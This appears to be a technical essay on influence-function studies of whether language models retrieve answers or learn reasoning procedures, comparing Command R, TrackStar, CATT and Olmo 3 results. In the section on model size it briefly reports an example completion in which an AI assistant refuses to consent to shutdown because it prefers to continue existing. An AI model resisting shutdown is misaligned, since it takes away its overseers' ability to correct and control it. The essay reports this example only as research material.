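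Word order may explain some of the low ranks. Grosse and colleagues found that a training text has a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt come before phrases related to the completion. A page that says "21 is 3 times 7" contains the answer to 3 * 7, but it may do little to help a model write 21 after the multiplication.

### What a missing answer can show

Even when a model answers a factual question, the most influential documents often don't state the fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on English web pages and scored all 365 million passages, about 160 billion tokens, for influence. They tested 5,415 facts, such as the country in which a college is located. For 51.5% of the facts, at least one of the ten most influential passages stated the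 fact. An ordinary keyword search found such a passage in its top ten results for 84.5%.

Influence scores were worse than the keyword search at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages they ranked highly had more effect on the model's answers. Chang and colleagues measured this effect by training the model for one more step on a single passage and checking how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Passages with high influence scores raised it about two and a half times as much as passages from the keyword search. In one case, the model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, and the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The researchers suggest that in such cases the model guesses from associations between names and nationalities.

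This makes the factual questions a less clear baseline for retrieval. If the answers to factual questions are often missing from the top documents, a missing answer to a reasoning question isn't strong evidence against retrieval. The Command R study's evidence is the difference between the two kinds of question, and that difference depends on how common the answers are in the training data.

Very common answers may be especially hard to trace. Chang and colleagues found that the share of influential passages that stated a fact fell when the fact appeared more than 10,000 times in the training data. They attribute this partly to flawed test questions and partly to saturation. A model learns a very common fact early in training, so by the end, another statement of it produces almost no gradient. Influence functions use the gradients at the end of training, so they would give that statement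 a low score even if the model had learned the fact from thousands like it.

The answers to the arithmetic questions were in the sample, but saturation may have kept the documents containing them from scoring highly, since 5 - 3 = 2 is surely more common than almost any fact in the Command R study. Documents stating a well-known fact, such as the height of Mount Everest, can still rank at the top, but small sums are probably far more common. The slope questions would provide a better test because they involve rarer steps such as 47 - 28 = 19, but the researchers found hardly any answers to them in the sample.

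### Documents that show a method

The strongest evidence for the procedural account is that documents showing how to calculate a slope from two points ranked highly. They appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope queries with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. Seven of these documents are programs, and 13 contain the formula in mathematical notation.

One of the programs is a JavaScript function that takes the coordinates of two points. It checks whether the line through them is vertical, divides the difference in y by the difference in x, and returns the equation of the line. Another document is a multiple-choice question that asks for the slope of a line through two points and gives the correct formula as the solution. Neither excerpt contains any of the numbers in the queries, so these texts could have helped only with the method or the wording, not with the answers themselves.

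However, these documents make up a small part of the top rankings. Across each model's 20 lists of 100 documents, slope documents fill 38 of the 2,000 places for the 7B model and 51 for the 35B model, or about 2% and 3%. To describe the rest, Ruis and colleagues asked Command R+ to label how each of the top 500 documents related to its query. For the 7B model's slope queries, it labelled about three quarters of the documents as similar arithmetic on similar numbers and half as code that contains arithmetic.

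Command R+'s labels are not very reliable. It applied the label for mathematics that calculates the slope between two points to 25% of the query-document pairs (2,490 of 10,000), whereas the researchers had found such mathematics or code in only 2% of the places in the top 100. They may have missed some documents, but Command R+ also seems to have applied labels too freely. The researchers discarded its label for step-by-step reasoning after seeing it applied to almost every document.

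Read with that caution, the labels suggest that the influential documents differ between tasks. For arithmetic, the most common specific label was similar operations on other numbers, such as much larger ones, which fits the procedural account. For linear equations, Command R+ applied labels for unsolved equations 13,434 times and labels for mathematics that solves an equation for a variable 2,415 times. The first figure exceeds 10,000 because it combines two labels that could apply to the same document. A page of unsolved exercises doesn't show how to solve an equation, which fits the weak correlations for linear equations.

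A page of solutions to exercises on the order of operations shows how hard it is to separate answers from methods. It ranked second for the query (5 - 3) * 12. One solution replaces 2(5 - 3) with 2(2), which implies that 5 - 3 = 2, so the researchers counted the page as containing the answer to a step. This page and a document at rank 68 that contains 2 * 12 = 24 together make up one of the two complete answers in the 7B model's results.

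The same page was in the top 10 for 11 of the 20 arithmetic queries, so it probably ranked high for reasons other than this sum. Ruis and colleagues conclude the same, and if they are right, the search found only one reasoning query whose answer might have come from retrieval. The steps for that query were in documents ranked 67 and 83. The worksheet evaluates the brackets and then multiplies, as the model does in its reasoning traces, but its layout is also similar, with a short line for each operation.

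A document that answers one factual question can also rank high for others. The top document for the Everest question is a list of trivia questions and answers, including one that gives the mountain's name and height. It was in the top 10 for four factual queries, although the researchers mention only two that it answers. By contrast, a pest control company's page that gives "maggots" as the name for housefly larvae ranked sixth for that question with the 35B model and was never in the top 10 for another query.

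### Code and other sources

Ruis and colleagues also divided each source's share of the most influential documents by its share of the pretraining data. If this multiplier is 1, the source is as common among the most influential documents as in a random selection.

StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on programming, mathematics and other subjects, had the highest multiplier for reasoning queries. Among the top 50 documents, it was 50 for the 7B model and 62 for the 35B model. Math & Trivia, another source, had multipliers of 24 and 21. For factual queries, Math & Trivia had the highest multipliers, 27 and 16, and Wikipedia had 5 and 6.

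The main text of the paper gives a much lower figure for StackExchange, ten times its expected share. The two figures probably refer to different parts of the ranking. All the multipliers approach 1 as the selection grows from the top 50 documents to the top 500,000, so a figure of ten may describe a wider selection. The blog post gives the figure as "more than ten". Only small sources can have high multipliers, because a source can't supply more than 100% of the top documents. A multiplier of 62 therefore means StackExchange makes up at most 1.6% of the training data.

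Other code had a multiplier of about 2 for reasoning queries between the top 5,000 and the top 50,000 documents, compared with about 0.5 for factual queries. To check that these documents contained code, the researchers classified the 500 documents that appeared most often in the 7B model's top 5,000 lists for reasoning. The vast majority were related to code, compared with a small proportion in random samples of 500 documents.

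Ruis and colleagues call this evidence that code is important for mathematical reasoning. But the most harmful documents had almost the same pattern. StackExchange, Math & Trivia and code were again more common than in the training data, and the 500 documents that appeared most often in the lists of harmful documents were also mostly related to code. Code therefore has a large effect on the probability of reasoning traces, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. For example, a program that contains "7 - 4" followed by a semicolon might make the model less likely to write "= 3" after "7 - 4". The researchers leave open which kinds of code help and which harm.

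Code and StackExchange also had high multipliers for the control queries, which look like reasoning questions but require no calculation. Code's high ranking therefore can't be a specific sign of reasoning. It may reflect the mathematical vocabulary or the layout of the answers.

Two sources did have higher multipliers for real queries than for the controls. Scientific papers from arXiv, which the researchers grouped with Markdown text, had them for reasoning queries, and Wikipedia had them for factual queries. Ruis and colleagues suggest that these two sources may be the ones that matter for reasoning and recall. This is plausible for Wikipedia, which has articles about real places such as Belgium but not about invented ones such as the planet Zog. The arXiv result is harder to interpret, because research papers seldom explain how to subtract. To show whether a source improves reasoning,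 researchers would have to train models with and without it.

### Documents too rare for the sample

The contents of the top documents are also relevant to the objection that the sample of 2.5 billion tokens may lack the rare documents that reasoning depends on. If those documents are missing, the models might be retrieving answers from text the study did not score.

A rough calculation shows how rare the decisive documents would have to be for the sample to miss them all. If the full training data contained 1 trillion tokens, the sample would cover 0.25% of it. If each of the 60 different reasoning questions depended on 100 decisive documents, the sample would contain about 15 of these 6,000 documents on average, with almost no chance of containing none. If each question depended on only ten, the sample would contain 1.5 on average and none about 22% of the time. The extreme form of the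 objection therefore requires each answer to depend on only a handful of documents in the full training data.

A milder version, with 100 decisive documents per question, is harder to dismiss because the sample would still contain none for about 78% of the questions. Most rankings would then look as if no answer mattered. Only about 13 of the 60 questions would have a decisive document in the sample, and those should stand out with unusually high scores, as some of the factual questions do. But the total influence for reasoning queries varied little, which counts against this version.

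Ruis and colleagues reply that the top documents are relevant, but this doesn't answer the objection, because some documents must come first in any sample, and they can be relevant even if better ones are missing. The researchers also reply that the sample contains answers to many of the reasoning traces, and that these answers don't rank high. This is a much better argument, but it works only for arithmetic. For slopes and linear equations, the researchers found three steps in total, so they couldn't observe how most of the answers would have ranked.

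The correlations between similar queries, which the researchers also cite, are not evidence about text outside the sample. The scores in the sample would still correlate even if a model learned the wording of a slope calculation from thousands of common pages and the result of 47 - 28 from a few rare ones.

The researchers' remaining argument is that the results don't hold for the control queries. This is mostly true of the correlations but not of the sources, since code ranked high for the controls too. The controls also can't show what the sample is missing, because the researchers scored them on the same 5 million documents.

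Scoring all of the training data would settle the question, and Chang and colleagues show that this is possible for a corpus of 160 billion tokens. They compressed the gradient of each passage to about 65,000 numbers and stored the results in an 87-terabyte index. It would take less computation to search all of the Command R training data for the exact steps in the slope questions and calculate influence scores only for the documents found. If pages containing 47 - 28 = 19 scored far higher than the JavaScript function for the question that needs this step, the objection would be correct for that question.

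## Whether influence scores track method or format

A program that calculates a slope might rank high for a slope question because it shows the method, or because it shares symbols and layout with the model's answer. Both explanations assume that high-ranking documents affect what a model writes. Ruis and colleagues tested this assumption by removing highly ranked training examples and retraining the model.

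### Removing examples and retraining

Influence scores estimate changes in log-probability, and Ruis and colleagues knew of no earlier work showing that the scores also predict whether a model's written answers are correct. So they fine-tuned a 7B model, Cohere's Command 2, on two sets of reading questions. In DROP, the model answers a question about a passage in a few words of its own, often after adding, subtracting or counting. In RACE, it picks an answer from several options.

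For each set, the researchers scored every fine-tuning example for its influence on 50 validation questions. They removed the highest-scoring examples and fine-tuned the original model again five times, with the data in a different order each time. They repeated the procedure with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on Wikipedia text, where they measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse.

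Random selection and TracIn served as baselines for EK-FAC in choosing what to remove. Random removal shows how much performance drops just from having less data. TracIn, an older attribution method, takes the dot product of a training example's gradient and a test example's gradient at several points during training, weights each product by the learning rate, and adds them up. When only the final model is available, it reduces to the dot product of the two final gradients, without any curvature information.

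| Method of choosing examples | DROP accuracy, 2,000 of 8,000 removed | RACE accuracy, 2,500 of 10,000 removed | Wikipedia perplexity, 300 of 4,656 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 | 0.81 | 22.15 |
| TracIn | 0.43 | 0.79 | 22.45 |
| EK-FAC | 0.38 | 0.74 | 23.05 |

On DROP, the model answered nine or ten fewer questions out of 50 correctly when examples were removed by EK-FAC score than when they were removed at random, which is good evidence that the scores identify examples that matter. The evidence that curvature helps is weaker for accuracy, because EK-FAC's lead over TracIn is two or three questions on each set. If the spreads reported for the five runs are standard deviations, both leads are less than two standard errors. EK-FAC had the larger effect in seven of the eight comparisons at different removal sizes, but these overlap, because each larger set of removed examples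 contains the smaller ones. EK-FAC's advantage is clear for perplexity. Ruis and colleagues suggest that curvature matters more with longer training, and they trained GPT-2 for three passes over the data but the 7B model for only one.

All of these tests removed fine-tuning examples, not pretraining documents. Ruis and colleagues say that removing pretraining documents to test a 7B model would be extremely expensive, even on part of the data. Fine-tuning on DROP is very different from pretraining, because it uses 8,000 examples that all resemble the test questions, while pretraining uses a vast number of documents, most of them about something else.

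The tests also can't show why an example matters. The researchers counted a DROP answer as correct only if it matched the expected answer exactly, so a model that wrote a full sentence instead of "12" would get no credit. Examples that taught the model to answer in one or two words would therefore be very influential, and removing them would lower accuracy even if the model could still subtract.

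*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a less encouraging experiment on pretraining data, in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens. Dropping the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made perplexity 21% worse. The scores did contain the right signal, but ranking whole documents obscured it, because each document's score mixed the influence of toxic text with that of shared function words and of isolated unusual tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues corrected for these distortions and suppressed particular tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

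### What the calculation leaves out

The removal tests can't show how much accuracy the Command R scores lose by leaving out the fine-tuning data and the attention layers, for which EK-FAC is not properly defined. Ruis and colleagues compared their simplified scores with a fuller calculation on a small model, but agreement between two approximations doesn't show that either one matches the results of retraining.

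Each score also estimates the effect of only a single document, which is small if other documents can take its place. Removing all the interchangeable documents together could have a much larger effect than the sum of their scores suggests. As Matlin and colleagues point out, summed document scores do not measure the effect of a group. The Command R totals add the scores of thousands of documents, many of them probably redundant. Low totals for reasoning could therefore mean that each document has many substitutes, not that the models depend little on arithmetic pages as a whole.

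Even for one document, an influence score does not exactly predict what retraining would do. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, therefore interprets influence only as how the trained model responds when a sentence is given more weight.

### The same questions in different formats

In ordinary training data, method and format usually go together. Slope calculations tend to contain fractions and coordinates, and tests of factual knowledge tend to be multiple-choice. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated the two by rewriting the same questions in different answer formats.

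They used five benchmarks: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (reading comprehension), GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science) and CRUXEval (predicting a program's output). They combined each with seven answer formats in three classes. Two formats required a judgment (True/False or Yes/No), four required choosing among labeled options (A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4), and one required the answer in JSON, a notation for structured data. Depending on the format, the correct answer to a GSM8K question might be "True", "B" or JSON containing 109. The researchers took 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets.

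For each example, the researchers calculated the gradient of the loss on the answer alone. They left out the parameters that represent individual vocabulary items, so that two answers would not look similar just because they shared a word. They then measured the cosine between gradients from different datasets, which is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

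Single gradients are noisy, and noise makes two datasets look less alike than they are. Kim and colleagues therefore measured how well the examples within each dataset agreed with one another. If every gradient is a direction common to its dataset plus independent noise, the similarity between the common directions of datasets A and B is

c(A, B) / √(c(A, A) × c(B, B))

where c(A, B) is the average cosine between examples from A and examples from B, and c(A, A) is the average between different examples within A. For instance, if the averages within the two datasets are 0.16 and 0.25 and the average between them is 0.08, the corrected similarity is 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4. The correction estimates how alike the datasets are as wholes. Two individual examples would be less similar than this.

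Corrected similarity was near 0.4 between datasets from different benchmarks with the same class of format, but near 0 between versions of the same benchmark in different classes of format. The 280 pairs that shared neither a benchmark nor a class of format averaged -0.001, and none exceeded 0.03. So a mathematics question answered "B" resembled a science question answered "3" much more than it resembled other mathematics questions answered in JSON. The pattern held for eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, at checkpoints from early in pretraining onwards, and after fine-tuning.

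Kim and colleagues then looked for the same preference in LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data. At several checkpoints, LESS compares the gradients of candidate examples with those of a few examples from a target task, and it keeps the 5% of candidates that match best. Xia and colleagues, who developed LESS, say it goes beyond surface form and finds examples of the reasoning skills a task needs. They had released the examples it selected from a pool of about 270,000, which included none from the target benchmarks.

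In the data LESS selected for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, answers consisting of an option letter were 3.7 times as common as in the pool. For BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common, and for TyDi QA, which has short answers, short answers were 1.9 times as common. LESS keeps 5% of the pool, so it kept about 18% of the candidates with letter answers for MMLU and rejected most candidates in the matching format. Long answers made up 68% of the pool but about 14% of the MMLU selection. Selecting by format isn't necessarily a fault. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that examples in the right format often improve benchmark scores, and dispute only the claim that such examples share a skill with the target.

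### Format in the Command R scores

These results matter most for the correlations between queries, which depend on how similar the queries' gradients are. If gradients reflect format, two slope questions with the same layout could correlate strongly even if the models had learned nothing general about slopes.

There are good reasons to doubt that the finding transfers directly. Kim and colleagues used answers without any working. The gradient of an answer that is only "B" can reflect little of the method, whereas a reasoning trace for a slope problem includes each subtraction and the division. They also did not correct for curvature, and that correction could shrink directions shared by a lot of text, including some that encode layout. Finally, they distinguish the influence of pretraining documents on a model's output from the similarity of fine-tuning examples.

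The Command R correlations nevertheless fell when the format changed. The slope pair with a correlation of 0.55 apparently differed mainly in its line breaks. Two arithmetic pairs show a similar contrast, although all four questions require working out the brackets and then multiplying. The scores for (5 - 3) * 12 and (4 - 2) * 15, whose completions have the same wording, correlate at 0.94. The scores for (5 + 6) * 10 and (6 + 10) * 6 correlate at only 0.49, and in one of these completions the model used a longer sentence to introduce the second step. The first pair also shares the intermediate result 2, so wording may not account for the whole difference.

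The Command R control queries can't separate method from format, because most of them lack both the calculation and the layout of a worked solution. A better control would have the same layout as a slope trace but apply a different method.

The contents of the top documents provide better evidence for the procedural account. A JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line doesn't look like a numbered explanation in English, so shared layout is a poor explanation for its rank. It does share words with the trace, such as "slope", "x1" and "y2", but influence scores measure more than shared words. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve ways of ranking training data on seven fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the models' internal states, separate text-embedding models, or only word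 overlap. Methods that used different kinds of information agreed little. Where they did agree, the causes included overlapping words and artifacts of the prompts, as well as similar task structure.

### A crossed experiment

An experiment to determine whether influence scores track method or format would have to vary the two independently in both the training documents and the questions. Researchers could write thousands of documents showing how to either calculate a slope or solve a linear equation, with half of each kind in numbered steps and half in continuous prose. They would then train a model on these documents mixed with ordinary pretraining text, and ask it to calculate a slope in numbered steps, using numbers that appear in none of the documents.

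| Document | Score if only method matters | Score if only format matters |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, numbered steps | High | High |
| Slope, prose | High | Low |
| Equation, numbered steps | Low | High |
| Equation, prose | Low | Low |

The two middle rows are the informative ones. If slope calculations in prose scored well above equations in numbered steps, the scores would depend more on method than on format, and the Command R correlations would be much stronger evidence of procedural knowledge.

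High scores for documents with numbered equations would still be accurate, because influence scores cover the whole completion, including its line breaks and numbering, and documents with numbered steps do make these more probable. To isolate the effect of method, the researchers would need to compare the slope completion with one that has the same layout but uses the wrong method, such as dividing the change in x by the change in y. Subtracting a document's score for the wrong completion from its score for the right one should cancel most of the effect of format. Sindlinger and colleagues use this kind of contrast for grammar, comparing "The boy hurt himself" with "The boy hurt herself".

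Their study also shows how to do the last step, retraining. They removed all the sentences with a particular grammatical construction from the pretraining data and trained a second model on the rest, to verify that the first model had learned the construction from those sentences. They did the same for facts. They point out that Ruis and colleagues had not explicitly checked whether influential documents have the properties relevant to the model's behaviour. In their own experiments, on GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, the influential examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the construction or fact in question.

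In the crossed experiment, the researchers would retrain the model without each of the four groups of documents in turn and measure its accuracy on slope questions in both layouts. If the model had learned a method that doesn't depend on layout, removing the prose slope calculations would lower its accuracy on numbered slope questions too. The main difficulty is that a model small enough to retrain several times might not learn to calculate slopes at all, in which case the experiment would have to test a simpler method.

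A rough version would need no training, because Ruis and colleagues released the correlations for all pairs of queries. Anyone could sort the 190 pairs of slope questions by layout similarity and check how much of the correlation remains when the layouts differ.

### Invented facts and rules

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduces CATT, a benchmark that measures how often influence scores find the right documents when those documents are known. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented material that could not have been in its pretraining data, so a correct answer could only come from documents they had written.

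In one task, the model learned 50 invented functions, each of which always returns its own invented symbol, whatever the input. Between 1 and 50 documents described each function, in styles ranging from a tutorial to a cheat sheet. The test questions used the phrase "The output of", which appeared in none of these documents. Some versions also included distractors, single lines that copy the question's wording and end in the right symbol but are about a different function.

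The researchers measured recall. If 50 documents describe a function, recall is the share of them that appear among the 50 highest-ranked documents for a question about it. EK-FAC's recall was 0.70 with one document per function and 0.45 with 50, compared with 0.02 for a random ranking. The recall of TRAK, another gradient method with a curvature correction, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Distractors lowered EK-FAC's recall and reduced TRAK's to almost zero. All the other gradient methods, including TracIn, stayed below 0.35 throughout. A keyword search did well because each function's name appears in both the question and the documents that describe it.

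The other task is closer to learning a procedure. Each of 50 invented rules assigns a type of object to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch, based on one of its four properties. For example, luggage with a red strap goes to Birch, whether or not it is torn, locked or heavy. Each document states a rule and shows eight of the 16 possible combinations of properties. The questions use the other eight combinations and a new word for the object, such as "valise" instead of "suitcase". With 50 documents per rule, the model answered 96% of the questions correctly. Changing the property that mattered usually changed its answer, and changing the others rarely did, so it had learned to apply the rule.

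But no gradient method had a recall above 0.32 on this task. The documents for all 50 rules have the same layout, so a method can identify the relevant ones only by their content. Some of the apparent errors may reflect real influence. A document about sorting fruit could make "Birch" more probable as an answer about luggage, but the benchmark would count retrieving it as an error.

### Confident predictions and small gradients

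The researchers traced much of the failure to the way the usual loss treats tokens that a model already predicts well. If the model gives a token the probability p, then

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log[p / (1 − p)])

For a token the model predicts with probability p, the gradient of the ordinary loss is the same size as the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by (1 − p). As p approaches 1, this factor vanishes, though the log-odds gradient does not. The factor is 0.001 for a token with a probability of 0.999 and 0.6 for one with a probability of 0.4. After training, the model is often nearly certain of the tokens that state a fact, so they contribute almost nothing to the document's score, and the less predictable words around them dominate it.

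When the researchers used log-odds gradients, one relevant document in the rules task rose from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12. Also limiting each document to its ten highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points on average, depending on the method. They also tested the change on an existing benchmark of real facts by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model. Accuracy fell by 30% when standard EK-FAC ranked the documents and by 46% when the revised version did.

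CATT is a limited guide to the Command R scores because it concerns fine-tuning, its answers are one token long, and each of its rankings contains at most a few thousand documents. But the factor (1 − p) follows from the loss, so it applies to pretraining documents too. This factor causes the saturation that may have kept pages with very common sums from ranking high in the Command R study.

The same factor affects the query. In a reasoning trace, a model may be almost certain of the digit after "7 - 4 =" but unsure whether to begin with "First" or "To find". Its gradient then depends mainly on the choice of words, and so do the scores of all 5 million documents. This might explain why the particular numbers in a question had so little effect on the Command R correlations. If so, the researchers' suggestion that the attention layers determine the numbers would not be needed to explain the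 result. Scoring the digits and the surrounding words separately would show which the slope programs and worksheets had made more probable.

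## Other attribution studies of reasoning, 2023 to 2026

If models draw on different kinds of text for facts and for procedures, the difference should also appear in other models, with other training data and other ways of calculating influence. Researchers published four more relevant attribution studies between 2023 and 2026. Only one, on the open model Olmo 3, was designed to compare reasoning with knowledge, and it found a different split.

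### Model size and the kind of text that matters

Before 2023, the largest model anyone had analysed with influence functions was an image model with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues studied language models larger than that and found that bigger models draw on more abstractly related text.

In one example, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses because it would prefer to continue existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the influential texts include a news article about a governing coalition that has "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, they include a science fiction passage in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

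The word problem about hair clips followed the same pattern, while simple factual queries did not. This difference resembles the contrast between facts and procedures, but a simpler explanation is that a small model that can't solve a word problem may have only familiar phrases to help it predict the fine-tuned assistant's solution. The queries also included one about binary search, a standard way of finding an item in a sorted list, but a few examples can't establish how mathematics and code differ from facts in general.

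Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was spread over many documents, and concluded that typical outputs don't come from memorizing a few of them. That conclusion covers all kinds of queries, so it doesn't show whether reasoning differs from recall.

The scores describe small changes around the finished model, and the researchers expect them to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a complex circuit. This matters especially for procedures, because if a model learns to subtract through such a reorganisation, the documents that caused it could have low scores.

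Chang and colleagues found a related effect of size for facts when they compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The larger the model and the longer its training, the more often the influential passages stated the fact in question. But the influential passages and the passages that stated the fact never matched completely. Even for the largest model, one training step on a sentence with a high influence score raised the probability of the answer about 1.7 times as much as a step on a Wikipedia sentence that states the fact.

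Some of the other influential passages support an inference. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. For a question about the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage was a listing for a recording by an Amsterdam orchestra. These cases are another reason to doubt that factual questions are a clean baseline for retrieval.

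### What TrackStar removes from the scores

Chang and colleagues call their method TrackStar. It starts from the same kind of gradients as EK-FAC but compresses them, so that researchers can store the result for every document and reuse it for new queries. For a document or query with loss gradient ∇L, TrackStar calculates

g = R^(−1/2) P (∇L / √V)

V holds the typical squared size of each parameter's gradient, which the training software already records. Dividing the gradient by the square root of V keeps a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating the score. P is a random projection that compresses the gradient while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. R corrects for curvature. The influence score is the cosine between the document's g and the query's g.

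The cosine matters because long, irrelevant passages often have large gradients. Chang and colleagues tested several versions on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. A plain dot product put a sentence stating the fact in the top ten for 11% of facts. Using the cosine instead raised this to 36%, and the full method reached 50%. But a cosine ignores the size of the gradients, so TrackStar can't be used to test the Command R finding that single documents affect reasoning less than recall.

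The curvature correction would cause a different problem for reasoning. Chang and colleagues estimate part of R from the queries to suppress the roughly 1,000 gradient components that the queries most share. For factual queries, these components mostly reflect the question's template, such as "is located in the following country". For twenty questions about slopes, they would probably also reflect the method for calculating a slope. TrackStar could therefore rank procedural documents lower and rank documents higher if they match the numbers in one question.

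Chang and colleagues released the most influential passages for arithmetic and commonsense prompts, but their quantitative tests cover only facts, which limits how far others can rely on the arithmetic results.

### Reasoning and knowledge in Olmo 3

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used TrackStar on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They chose four multiple-choice benchmarks that cover different subjects and are meant to test different abilities.

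| | Social | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | SocialIQA (10,000 questions) | ARC-Challenge (1,172) |
| Knowledge | MMLU Social Sciences (3,077) | MMLU STEM (3,018) |

SocialIQA contains questions about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. If models draw on a distinct kind of text when they reason, these two benchmarks should have similar sources, which should differ from the sources for the MMLU tests.

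The researchers sorted the web pages and PDF documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. One group, for example, is questions and answers about social life. They took up to 10,000 documents from each group, about 5.68 million in all. As in the Command R study, they computed the document gradients with the base model and the query gradients with a version of it that had been trained further.

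Matlin and colleagues considered single-document scores too noisy to interpret, so they averaged the scores within each group. If the errors were independent, averaging 10,000 scores would make the typical error 100 times smaller, but it wouldn't remove errors that all the documents in a group share. They also averaged the gradients of all the questions in a benchmark before scoring, so the results can't show whether two questions that need the same procedure draw on the same documents.

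Finally, they standardized the 576 averages for each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Readers can therefore compare which groups matter, but can't tell whether documents matter more for knowledge than for reasoning.

The two reasoning benchmarks, SocialIQA and ARC-Challenge, were not much alike, and their scores correlated at 0.22 over the 576 groups. SocialIQA's scores correlated even less with those of MMLU Social Sciences (0.06) and MMLU STEM (0.09). ARC-Challenge and the two MMLU benchmarks were much more similar to one another. Technical documentation was the most influential format for all three, while customer support was the most influential for SocialIQA.

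The paper's text gives the correlations among those three as 0.76 to 0.86, but two captions give 0.53 to 0.86. The wider range is probably right, because the researchers also report that the average correlation among the three is 0.52 higher than SocialIQA's average correlation with them. This implies an average of about 0.64 among the three, which is below the narrower range.

Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace* (2026) concludes that social-science knowledge looked more like scientific knowledge and reasoning than like social reasoning. The main division was therefore between SocialIQA and everything else, rather than between reasoning and knowledge.

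This is only weak evidence against the Command R contrast, because the benchmarks don't separate facts from procedures. MMLU STEM counts as knowledge here but includes mathematics and physics questions that require calculation, while many ARC-Challenge questions depend on knowing a scientific fact. The query gradients cover only the correct answer, with no written working. The sample also omits Olmo 3's separate training collections of code, mathematics, arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles, which resemble the sources that stood out in the Command R study.

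### One unusual group of documents

One group, customer support about literature, has a large effect on these results. It consists mainly of short, conversational questions and answers like those in book clubs, averaging about 245 words. Its standardized score was +16.0 for SocialIQA, compared with -1.9 for ARC-Challenge, -7.3 for MMLU Social Sciences and -5.8 for MMLU STEM.

Because the scores have a standard deviation of 1, their squares add up to 576 over the 576 groups. The square of 16 is 256, so this one group accounts for 44% of the variation in SocialIQA's scores. Leaving it out and recalculating from the published figures raises SocialIQA's correlations with the other benchmarks to between 0.34 and 0.37, so SocialIQA still differs from them, but by much less.

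The customer support group also affects the researchers' claim that social and scientific subjects differ more for reasoning than for knowledge. The largest difference between SocialIQA and ARC-Challenge for any topic was 0.91, for literature, and the largest between the two MMLU tests was 0.63, for software development. Each topic's score is an average over 24 formats, so this group contributes (16.0 + 1.9) / 24, or about 0.75, of literature's 0.91. The next-largest difference between the reasoning benchmarks was 0.67, for travel.

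The group is also the study's clearest link between the two reasoning benchmarks, SocialIQA and ARC-Challenge. Its score was higher for questions the model answered correctly than for those it got wrong, by 13.1 on SocialIQA and 6.0 on ARC-Challenge, but it was lower by 2.2 on both MMLU tests. Ai2 suggests that conversational writing may help reasoning more widely. But on ARC-Challenge the group's score was negative even for correct answers, so these documents were still harmful there, though less so than for wrong answers.

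These scores describe the average document in a group, not how much the whole group contributed to training. The pretraining data contain about 34,000 customer support documents about literature and 44 million pieces of academic writing about science and technology. Sampling the groups equally reveals small groups that a random sample would miss, but it can't show which text contributed most to the model's abilities overall.

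### Unlearning the influential documents

To test whether the scores reflect real effects, Matlin and colleagues made Olmo 3 unlearn selected documents. Unlearning is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen text and is designed to preserve its performance on other text. For each benchmark and each of the 24 topics, they compared unlearning the 200 highest-scoring documents with unlearning random documents on the same topic. They ran each comparison with three random seeds, which gave 72 pairs per benchmark.

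| Benchmark | Accuracy before unlearning | Median extra loss from influential documents, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | 0.20 | -0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 | -0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | -0.26 | -0.43 to -0.09 |

The scores clearly passed this test only for SocialIQA. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. This experiment therefore does not support the part of the map that covers scientific reasoning, which is closest to the Command R questions.

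The size of the control sets is uncertain. The paper describes them as equal in size to the influential sets, but HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the project's data page, says that they contained 1,000 documents. If so, the SocialIQA result is stronger than it looks, because 200 influential documents did more damage than five times as many random ones. The weak results for the other benchmarks would be less informative, because the control sets may have done more damage just by being larger.

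Other results suggest that high influence is a poor guide to which data a model's accuracy depends on. Technical documentation about industry had the highest influence score for both MMLU tests. But when the model unlearned documents on industrial topics, accuracy on MMLU STEM changed only a tenth as much as the average for the other three benchmarks, and accuracy on MMLU Social Sciences changed even less.

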